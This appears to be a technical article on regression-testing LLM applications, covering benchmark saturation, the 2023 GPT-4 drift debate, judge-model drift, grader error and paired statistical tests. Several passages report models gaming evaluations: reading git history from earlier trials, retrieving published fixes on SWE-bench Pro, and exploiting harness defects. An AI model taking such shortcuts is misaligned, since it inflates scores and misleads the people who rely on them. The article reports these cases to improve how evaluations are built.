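Capability evals wear out as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when the top models score near the highest level yet reached and the differences between them are too small to tell from noise. To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone would produce):

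*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, *S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a benchmark with *n* cases had only √*n*, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. For a benchmark of 400 cases on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their method gives *S* ≈ 0.86, which is highly saturated, but counting all 400 cases gives about 0.05. When they tried the full count on their own data, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore better supported than the finding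 that nearly half are saturated.

A saturated benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test can no longer separate them. Either way, it can't measure further progress. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. Qodo's evals gave the model a single attempt at each coding problem, but its gains were on longer and more complex work. Qodo had to build a new eval to measure those gains.

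The same saturated suite can be very good at detecting loss. Suppose a suite has 200 cases and the application passes each of them 99% of the time. A run produces about 2 failures, and the totals from two runs of an unchanged application typically differ by about 2. A change that breaks ten cases completely adds about 10 failures, which is easy to notice. If the application instead passes each case half the time, a run produces about 100 failures, and two unchanged runs typically differ by about 10. Breaking ten cases then adds only about 5 failures, because the application was already failing those cases half the time, and an increase of 5 is hard to distinguish from the usual difference between runs.

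However, a suite of easy cases can miss a decline on harder ones. An assistant that easily handles single-item refunds may still pass all those cases after a change that breaks its handling of split payments. The most useful graduated cases are those that took some work to get right.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of task. In one, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

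The June GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to reason. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it labeled nearly every number composite. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the drop occurred because the instruction no longer worked.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, told them to return only code, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in triple backquotes, which make text display as a code block in a chat window but are not valid Python, so the code could not run. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70%, while the March version stayed at 52%.

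Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed the popular reading of these results in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capability, which comes mostly from its initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust regularly with cheaper fine-tuning. A model can have a capability and not display it in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, although users might now need slightly different prompts to bring it out.

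The first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* tested four tasks. On code, it checked only whether a reply would run as it stood, not whether the code was correct. On primes, it reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in the test was prime. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 was guessing rather than checking for factors. The March model nearly always guessed "prime", and the June model nearly always guessed "composite".

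The final version of the paper added composites, and the score still fell by 33 points, but that test has a weakness too. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A program that checked only the last digit, rejecting those numbers and calling the rest prime, would score about 84%, the same as the March GPT-4. This may be a coincidence, and when Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers, they judged the reasoning mostly sound. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors to rule out such shortcuts, so the final figures don't refute them. The final figures on code support them, because GPT-4 did at least as well in June as in March once the backquotes were removed.

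On the same 50 problems, a product that ran GPT-4's code automatically went from 26 successes to 5, while a capability eval that stripped the formatting would have recorded an improvement from 26 to 35. Both results are correct, but the first measures an application whose harness expects bare code, and the second measures the model's ability to program. A developer who saw only the capability result would have upgraded and broken the product, but the product's result alone might have led them to reject a model that needed one extra line in the harness.

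The shop could have the same trouble if its harness looked for refund requests in the model's text. A new model might apply the policy as well as the old one and write a correct request for order 4417, but put it inside a code block. The harness would treat the output as an ordinary reply, show the customer a few lines of code and stop, without issuing the refund. Many providers now return tool requests in a separate field, which removes this risk, but applications still read labels, dates and database queries out of plain text. Even a change in capitalization can break that step. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and the share of replies that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalized the word.

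A change in a model's output format can also help an application. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering agent built with the LangChain framework. Its exact-match score with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one of the March failures they examined, the model had found the right answer but had not written it in the format the framework could read.

Models' behaviour has continued to change since then while their names stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was run twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two runs.

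### Why a better benchmark score does not settle an upgrade

The strongest recent evidence comes from a task that resembles a component of a search product. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query, and compared the grades with human assessors' grades. They kept two prompting methods fixed and changed only the model. In UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. In EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers each question on a prepared list, and a fixed rule turns the ratings into a grade.

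On the same data, replacing GPT-4o Mini with the newer GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under UMBRELA but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under EXAM. No single benchmark score for GPT-5 Mini could have predicted both results, because both set-ups used it for the same job. Across both datasets, 28% of the UMBRELA grades went from right to wrong. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, since the overall scores varied by less than 0.1 points when Yu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment three times with Google's Gemini Flash models.

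Benchmark averages can also lead to the wrong shortlist of models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a tool that selects benchmark questions to match an application's language, subject and required skills. In each of five scenarios, including an English legal chatbot and a Korean museum guide, the matched questions produced a different top five from a generic mixture. Some regressions are too narrow to show up in an average. *ReCatcher* (2025), a regression-testing tool for models that write code, found that GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing imports, the lines that load the libraries a program needs.

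Sometimes the old and new models have no benchmark in common. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which strong models had scored close to the maximum. A team whose current model has scores only on those tests can't calculate even a rough difference between it and the new model.

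Published benchmark scores are still an easy way to decide which models to try, and a team can also reuse a benchmark's procedure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating that procedure on tasks from the team's own finished work, with the original instructions and the code as it stood before the change. The result then measures performance on the kind of work the application will do.

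### When a benchmark is the regression test

The same set of cases can serve as either kind of eval, depending on how people use it. The 50 LeetCode problems served both purposes, depending on whether the researchers removed the formatting first. Public benchmarks also work as regression tests for model servers, the software that runs a model and returns its output. Moonshot publishes reference scores for its open model Kimi K2.6 in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* so that users can check whether another host runs the model correctly. One of the scores is 98.4% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. A score that high leaves almost no room to measure progress, but a faulty server could easily lower it.

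AWS Neuron's *Dataset Evaluation Design* describes a similar check for servers on Amazon's chips. Engineers run a standard benchmark and investigate further if the score falls below a threshold. The document calls this the "coarsest, cheapest signal". The team behind vLLM (2026), a widely used open-source server, also runs accuracy evals before a release to catch silent failures that its ordinary tests miss.

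A general benchmark suits this job because only the software that runs the model changes. An error in that software can corrupt the model's calculations on any subject, so contest mathematics problems may expose it as well as refund requests would. But a mathematics score can't show that the shop's assistant has started to approve $120 refunds without involving a human, or that its harness can no longer read the model's tool requests.

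## How is a before-and-after comparison set up?

Suppose customers complain that the support assistant's replies are too long, and a developer adds one line to the system prompt: "Keep every reply under 60 words." In April 2026, Anthropic added a similar line to its coding agent's prompt and removed it four days later because it had hurt code quality, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. To find out whether the 60-word limit breaks anything, the developer's team has to collect cases, write graders, keep everything except the prompt at the same version, and run the old and new prompts under the same conditions.

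### Collecting the cases

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. Teams often put off writing evals because they think they need hundreds of cases, but most changes early in development have large effects, which a small suite can detect. A mature application needs more cases, or harder ones, because its changes tend to have subtler effects.

The easiest test cases to collect are the ones developers already try by hand before a release, such as asking for a refund on a cracked kettle. The bug tracker and the support queue supply more, and the team can start with the failures that hurt customers most. But support tickets contain only the failures that somebody noticed and minded, and a customer who receives the same refund twice may well not report it. Arize therefore suggests having a cheap model sort through the logged conversations that nobody has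 read and pick out unusual sequences of tool calls, including those that reached a good result in a suspicious way.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a test suite for Tursio, a product that turns business questions into database queries. Tursio's existing tests covered only the current workload, so the team drew 110 more questions from production. The easy questions name the operations they need, the moderate ones describe those operations in other words, and the hard ones omit a filter or sort order that the model has to infer. People still had to check the questions by hand.

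Anthropic considers a case good enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. If the shop's policy allows returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the count starts at purchase or delivery, two support managers may disagree about a request on day 31, and the case will add noise to the results. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution, an output known to pass every grader, to prove that the case is solvable. If a strong model fails a case in all of 100 attempts, the case itself is usually flawed.

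The suite also needs cases in which the assistant should not act. If every case ends in a refund, an assistant that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. The shop should include a customer who asks for a refund too late and one who asks about somebody else's order. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its chat product. Its team wrote some queries that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team still had to revise the prompt and the eval many times before the model searched about as often as it should. For the 60-word limit, the shop needs some requests where a short reply is better and some where it isn't, such as a request for step-by-step instructions for returning a fridge.

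Each incident becomes a permanent test case. In Anthropic's training material, the team that owned the incident writes the case. Suppose the assistant refunded an order twice because the customer wrote again while the first refund was pending. The team copies the relevant database rows as they stood before the second message, replaces the personal details, keeps the customer's wording and sets the criterion "no new refund". It then runs the case several times on both the faulty version and the repaired one. If the faulty version always passes, the case doesn't capture the cause of the incident.

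### Choosing graders

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses | Use in the shop's suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast, cheap, same verdict every time | Rejects good answers in a form nobody expected | Exactly one refund of $38; reply under 60 words |
| Language model ("judge") | Copes with free text | Verdicts vary, costs more, needs checking against people | Reply names the amount and destination, and makes no false promise |
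| Person | Best available judgement | Slow and expensive | A sample of replies, to check the judge |

Anthropic recommends grading outputs with code where possible, using a model where code won't work, and using people mainly to check the model's grades. A model judge works better with one narrow question at a time. Anthropic and Evidently AI, which makes testing software, both recommend a separate yes-or-no judge for each criterion. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

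Evidently AI's tutorial shows why checking only the length of shorter replies is not enough. It compares new answers with reference answers on length, correctness and style, and treats a style mismatch only as a warning. In its toy data, the first set of new answers includes one that is too long. After another prompt change, every answer is short enough, but one is wrong.

Graders should normally check what the agent produced instead of requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches the designer didn't foresee. Anthropic's sample refund case does require a call that verifies the customer's identity, which makes sense because verifying identity is a business rule. A grader that checked only the final database would pass an agent that skipped this step, much as τ-bench passes an agent that never asks the customer to confirm.

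A team can measure how often an automatic grader is wrong by comparing its grades with people's. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to replace the model behind a question-answering service for contact-centre staff, which handles 5.3 million chats a month. First, three people graded 146 answers together without seeing the automatic grades. On the company's own test questions, the best automatic grader accepted an estimated 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. An off-the-shelf relevance score accepted 81% of the wrong ones.

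These errors shrink the differences that a regression eval is looking for. Let *c* be the true share of correct answers, *t* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured pass rate is then *tc* + *f*(1 − *c*), and the measured difference between candidate and baseline is

(*t* − *f*)(*c*_candidate − *c*_baseline)

With *t* = 0.905 and *f* = 0.375, the first factor is 0.53, so a real fall of 10 points would look like a fall of about 5. Casey and colleagues correct for this and include the uncertainty in *t* and *f* in the result. The formula is correct only if the grader errs equally often on both versions, which may not be true. If wrong claims are easier to spot in short replies, the shop's candidate could score lower than the baseline without being worse.

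Estimating *f* requires a hand-graded sample with enough wrong answers. Casey and colleagues dropped one public test set from the comparison because it had too few. The shop's baseline is usually right, so its team should add bad replies to the sample.

### When the judge changes

The judge is usually a model hosted by a provider too, and the provider can update or retire it. If the team grades the baseline in September and the candidate in November with a stricter version of the judge, the score can fall because of the new judge, and the team may wrongly blame the prompt edit.

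Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured what such updates do. They had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, with the same prompt and settings. They describe the score that judge version *v* gives to item *x* as

*s*ᵥ(*x*) = *g*ᵥ(*w*ᵥ · *z*(*x*) + *b*ᵥ)

Here *z*(*x*) is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, *w*ᵥ is the weight it gives to each, *b*ᵥ is its general leniency, and *g*ᵥ converts the total to the final score. If only *b* changes, every item's score moves in the same direction, and a simple correction can restore the old scale. If *w* changes, some pairs of items swap ranks, and no correction of the old scores can predict which pairs. If *g* flattens, nearly all items get the same score.

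| Judge update | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Replacement beyond that of an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's update changed which proposals ranked highest more than any other update did. The judge became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a team watching only the average score would have seen almost no change. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone reading a few of them would probably have thought it was working. The fault did not appear when the same judge reviewed code, so a test in one domain doesn't show that a judge works in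 another.

A newer judge model may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 moved grades by 45 points in one direction, and replacing 4.5 with 4.6 moved them by 133 points in the other. The second shift was about two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria.

The remedy is to store the baseline's complete outputs, not only its grades, so that the new judge can grade them along with the candidate's outputs. Suppose the old judge passed 96% of the baseline's replies, while the new judge passes 89% of those same replies and 90% of the candidate's. The drop from 96% to 90% then reflects a stricter judge, not a worse application. Inspect, the open-source eval software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a command for grading stored outputs again. According to UK AISI's *Scoring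 Workflow*, it adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, so a team can compare the two judges on identical text.

Rescoring puts both versions on the same scale, but it doesn't show whether the new judge is any good. For that, the team needs a fixed set of replies that people have graded, often called anchors. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses anchors to monitor a live product. A change in the product can't affect these replies or their human grades, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the grading instructions were made stricter instead, it identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs. If the alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, Li's rule always attributes both to the judge, so a real regression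 at the same time could go unnoticed until the team had dealt with the judge.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a team switches to a new judge. If the new judge's scores have collapsed to a single value, the team doesn't use it. If the ranking has changed, the team rescores everything or keeps the old judge. If only the average score has shifted, the team recalibrates. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing part of their data, so the thresholds are provisional, though the procedure gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of commercial models.

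Keeping the judge's version fixed avoids these shifts, but the judge may still give different verdicts on the same item. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two fixed versions of Claude Sonnet changed about 5% and 4% of their verdicts on one benchmark when they judged the same items again.

### Changing one thing and recording the rest

For the 60-word edit, the team's record might look like this:

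| Item | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's snapshot of 14 September | Same |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.3, thinking off | Same |
| System prompt | Version 31 | **Version 32** |
| Search index | Embedding model 2, policy pages of 1 November | Same |
| Tools and harness | Release 5.8 | Same |
| Cases and test database | Suite version 12 | Same |
| Judge | Fixed snapshot, rubric version 7 | Same |

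Arize advises recording the judge's prompt, model, rubric and output format together, because a small change in any of them can shift results across the whole suite. Eval software can fill in much of the record of a run. The information panel in UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, for example, shows the dataset, the scorers, the exact revision of the code and the number of tokens used.

Rerunning the baseline alongside the candidate is safer than comparing the candidate with last month's score, because some conditions can change without appearing in any record, such as the host that a gateway picks or the traffic on the provider's servers. If the two versions alternate within the same session, a slow hour at the provider affects both.

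A second run of the unchanged baseline is also useful as a control. *ACED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run experiments to find the cause of a problem, includes such runs. GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 50% of the problems in its first run and 35% in its second, with nothing changed. A developer who had edited the prompt between those two runs would have blamed the edit for the drop. The number of trials needed to rule out chance depends on the size of the regression that the team wants to catch.

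### Clean and realistic trials

Each trial should start from a fresh copy of everything the agent can read or change. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal evals by reading the git history (the log of past code changes) from earlier trials. Leftovers can also cause failures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which links to the data pointed to another run's folder. GPT-5.4 found its input folder empty, looked up the results of the paper in its task on the web and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 noticed the bad links and repaired them, so only GPT-5.4 lost the point.

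A shortcut can distort a comparison even when both versions can use it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that in 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two models widened from 12 points to 19.

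The agent shouldn't be able to find the grading code either. In the procedure Anthropic teaches, each run gets a scratch copy of the code with the eval files deleted, and grading uses a copy made before any run began.

The test environment should also resemble production. If the shop's test index holds only the current refund policy, the eval will never show what happens when search also returns last year's. Building a realistic environment takes work, and Buleandra, the Anthropic engineer whose talk Arize reports, said that "everybody is doing the hard thing." A startup Buleandra worked with, whose agent repairs computer infrastructure, asked for a shortcut. The answer was to build a simulated cluster that could be rewound and fill it with realistic data.

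Even a good environment sometimes breaks, and the team needs to label those failures separately from the agent's. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' trials, Opus 4.6 computed the right answer but ran out of time before the harness collected it. Discarding spoiled trials can bias the comparison. If the candidate calls the refund service more often, it will hit more timeouts, and discarding those trials would hide a problem that customers will have. The team should decide how to count spoiled trials before seeing the results, and apply the same rule to both versions.

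### Comparing case by case and reading transcripts

Suppose the team runs 40 cases five times on each version, and gets these results:

| Cases | Passes, baseline | Passes, candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 where long replies tended to make unsupported promises | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 3 with a refund split between a card and a gift card | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| The other 34 | 169 of 170 | 170 of 170 |
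| All 40 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |

The totals suggest almost no change, but the rows show that the new line fixed one problem and caused another. This can also happen in real evals. Nadgir and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 in two harnesses on 39 cases, and it scored 82.1% in both. The results differed on 12 cases, with six passing only in the first harness and six only in the second.

Grouping cases into slices by meaning makes such patterns easier to see. *CASPER* tests two prompt edits to a small coding agent. Performance got worse in 28 of 52 slices after the first edit, which changed the instructions for submitting finished work, and in 12 of 60 after the second.

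Next, someone reads the transcripts, the full records of the trials, starting with the cases whose results changed. In the split-refund trials, the transcripts show that the assistant refunded the right amounts but, to stay under 60 words, mentioned only the card. This failure is real, and the transcripts suggest a fix. In other cases, the eval may be at fault. Anthropic mentions tasks from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which agents were instructed to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. On such a task, a candidate that followed instructions more closely would look like a regression.

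Transcripts of passes need to be read as well as those of failures. Buleandra's nine-point gain looked good enough to report to Anthropic's researchers, until a side-by-side reading of the old and new transcripts showed that the new model was avoiding a defect in the harness. Nadgir and colleagues likewise found exploitable shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark's hardest level.

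Reading full transcripts is impractical when an agent works for hours. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating and measurement faults. These tools find only what they are set up to look for, so a person still has to judge whether a changed score reflects a better application.

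The team can now decide whether to ship the edit, drop it or revise it, ideally by a rule it set in advance. Here the obvious choice is to revise the line to "Keep replies short, but always state the amount and destination of every refund." The revised line is a new candidate, so the team runs the whole suite again.

### Finding the part responsible

When several things have changed, the team can remove them one at a time and rerun the suite after each removal, a method called ablation. Anthropic used it on the Claude Code prompt after users complained. Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of a regression from the line about length. When engineers removed lines one by one and used a broader set of evals, one eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Ablation would also suit the first edit in *CASPER*, which made at least three changes at once: it widened the condition for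 submitting, renamed the submission command and banned further work afterwards.

Ablation can mislead if the team counts only changed answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example, an arithmetic puzzle about how many hours some work will take. Removing the instruction to convert the units changed the answer in all five trials. Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed it in only one, although the answer could not be calculated without those numbers. The model had guessed a small number of hours instead, which usually matched its original answer.

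Testing one change at a time can also miss interactions. The standard way to find them is a two-by-two comparison, which runs all four combinations of two changes. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, supplies a striking example with a change of model and a change of harness. The scores come from the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*:

| | CORE-Agent harness | Claude Code harness |
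|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

With Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent as the baseline, changing only the model or only the harness lowered the score by 9 points, but changing both raised it by 27. A team that tried one change at a time would therefore have rejected both. The interaction is the new model's effect in the new harness minus its effect in the old one, which is 35.6 − (−8.9), or about 44 points. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so the 9-point drops, four tasks each, could be chance. The new model's 36-point gain in the new harness is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

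The same scores help explain how Opus 4.5 got from 42% to 95%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, switching the harness from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Researchers then corrected the grading of eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online, which raised it to 95%. Measured in that order, the harness accounts for about two-thirds of the rise, but its share might be smaller if the grading had been corrected first. On a later version of the benchmark with the faults repaired, Nadgir and colleagues measured 82% for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a gap of 8 points. The comparison is loose, because that version has different tasks and the harnesses ran with different reasoning settings, but it suggests that the faulty tasks had lowered CORE-Agent's score more than Claude Code's.

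For an application, the most useful two-by-two comparison often crosses the old and new model with the old and new prompt. The old model with the old prompt is the baseline. The new model with the old prompt shows the effect of upgrading only the model, and the new model with the new prompt is what the team hopes to ship. The old model with the new prompt is easy to forget, but it shows whether the new prompt is better in general or only suits the new model, and whether the team could safely switch back to the old model and keep the new prompt.

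Tripathi and colleagues report three of the four combinations of model and prompts for Tursio. With the old prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of the regression tests and GPT-4.1 passed 98%. With new, more explicit prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all of them. The new prompts therefore fixed the drop after the upgrade, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report how they performed on the old model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports all four combinations for two image generators, with prompts that people wrote for each. Running the old prompts on the new generator produced 52% of the total improvement, and switching to the new prompts produced the other 48%. Using the new prompts on the old generator produced little improvement.

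A new model doesn't always need a new prompt. Casey and colleagues tried five revised prompts on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better overall than the one they had written for Claude 3 Haiku. One revision looked about 8 points more accurate on the company's own questions, but the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2.1% to 7.5%, and the gain disappeared on a public test set. They could see the rise because they counted "I don't know" answers separately from wrong answers.

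Retrieval also needs its own score, because a wrong answer can come from a bad search or from a model that failed to use good results. For each case, the shop's team marks the policy passage that contains the answer. One grader checks whether the search returned that passage, and another checks the reply. If the passage is missing and the reply is wrong, the search is the first thing to check. If the passage is there and the reply is still wrong, the fault probably lies with the prompt, the model or the other passages. A right answer without the passage is also worth checking, because the model may have guessed. In doubtful cases, the team can skip the search and put the correct passage into the model's context. If the reply is still wrong, better search alone won't fix it. The team still judges the application by its final answers, because retrieval scores can rise while the answers stay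 the same, as Ren found in Zanzibar.

### What should trigger a run?

| Event | What the team runs |
|---|---|
| Edit to the prompt, tools, settings or harness | Baseline and candidate, before the change is merged |
| New model version or provider | The same, with a two-by-two if the prompt changes too |
| New ranking method or embedding model, or a major update to the policy pages | Retrieval scores and final answers |
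| New judge model or rubric | The human-graded anchors, then the stored outputs |
| Customer incident | A new case, on the faulty and the repaired version |
| A fixed time, such as every night | The version in use, with nothing changed |

Zhou lists changes to model versions, providers, prompt templates and ranking algorithms, along with major document updates, as triggers for running a frozen regression suite. Document updates are easy to miss because no developer has touched the code. They can also make the suite out of date. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days for Christmas, an assistant that correctly accepts a return on day 40 will fail a case written to require a refusal, so whoever updates the policy page also has to update the criteria.

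The nightly run is for changes the team didn't make, such as a provider moving an alias to a new model. For the team's own changes, Anthropic's training material describes connecting the suite to the system where developers propose and review edits. In its invented example, an insurer's coding agent follows a page of written instructions. A developer shortens the page and drops a line that forbids logging the contents of customer requests and responses. The line seems redundant because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. The edit triggers the suite, and in one case the agent writes code that logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. Four of the five checks pass, including the one that looks for tagged fields. The fifth fails and blocks the edit, and the developer puts the line back.

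## How can a real regression be told from chance variation?

Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 400 cases, and the team runs each case once on both versions. The baseline passes 340 cases (85%) and the candidate passes 328 (82%). The change may have made the assistant worse, but a second run of the unchanged baseline might also have passed only 328. Before blaming the change, the team has to work out how large a drop chance alone could produce.

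### Two kinds of noise

Chance affects the result in two ways. The application may pass a case in one trial and fail it in the next, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise. The score also depends on which cases the team happened to write, and 400 other, equally good cases might have given a different score, which Wang calls data noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two combine. Let *dᵢ* again be the candidate's chance of passing case *i* minus the baseline's. With *n* cases and *K* trials of each version per case, the variance of the measured average difference is

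Var = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/*K*) / *n*

Here ω², the data noise, is the variance of *dᵢ* across cases. The baseline's prediction noise, σ_A², is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over the cases, where *pᵢ* is the baseline's chance of passing case *i*. The candidate's prediction noise, σ_B², is defined the same way. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding cases reduces both kinds of noise, while repeating trials reduces only prediction noise.

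In a suite of 40 cases that each pass about 90% of the time, σ_A² and σ_B² are both 0.09. If ω² is 0.01, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 percentage points with one trial per case. Five trials per case reduce it to 3.4 points, but no number of trials can bring it below 1.6. Running the same 200 trials on 200 different cases would give a slightly lower standard error of 3.1 points, but somebody would have to write the other 160 cases.

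How much repetition helps therefore depends on which kind of noise is larger. Wang measured both kinds across many evals and more than 100,000 pairs of models. When both models answered the same questions, prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. On MATH500, a set of math problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would let a researcher detect differences about a quarter the size of those detectable with one answer. The gain is smaller on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A difference between two typical models there must reach about 8 points to be statistically significant with one answer per problem, and 2 to 4 points with averaging.

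Data noise is sometimes larger than prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8, but data noise was larger at 0.2. Most of Wang's pairs were also different models, whereas a baseline and a candidate usually have nearly everything in common. Wang expects averaging to help even more in such comparisons. But if a prompt edit completely breaks one kind of request and doesn't affect the rest, *dᵢ* is −1 for a few cases and 0 for the others, so most of the noise is data noise and extra trials add little.

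Data noise (ω²) matters only if the team wants to draw conclusions beyond its own suite. The team can ignore it when checking whether these 400 cases have got worse, but not when predicting what will happen to next month's customers. For that prediction, the formula treats the cases as a random sample of customers' requests. A suite built from past failures isn't a random sample, and no standard error accounts for that difference.

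### The paired test, step by step

The two totals, 340 and 328, leave out which cases changed. The full results are:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline passes** | 314 | 26 |
| **Baseline fails** | 14 | 46 |

There are 26 negative flips and 14 positive ones, which accounts for the net loss of 12.

An analyst who had only the totals would probably treat the runs as independent, as if each version had faced its own set of 400 cases. The standard error of the difference would then be

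√(0.85 × 0.15/400 + 0.82 × 0.18/400) ≈ 0.026

The observed drop of 0.03 is 1.14 times this standard error. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 13% of the time (p ≈ 0.13). The usual standard requires less than 5%, so the team could not conclude from this result that the change caused a regression.

That calculation overstates the noise because both versions faced the same cases. A hard case tends to be hard for both, so much of the luck in choosing the cases cancels out when the team compares the versions case by case. The statistician Quinn McNemar worked out in 1947 how to use this. The 360 cases on which the versions agree hold no information about which version is better, so the test ignores them. If the versions are equally good, each of the 40 flips is as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value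 is the chance of 26 or more heads in 40 tosses:

p = [C(40,26) + C(40,27) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 44.4 billion / 1,099.5 billion ≈ 0.040

C(40,26) is the number of ways to choose which 26 of the 40 flips are negative. On the same 800 trials, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.04 and the unpaired test gives 0.13.

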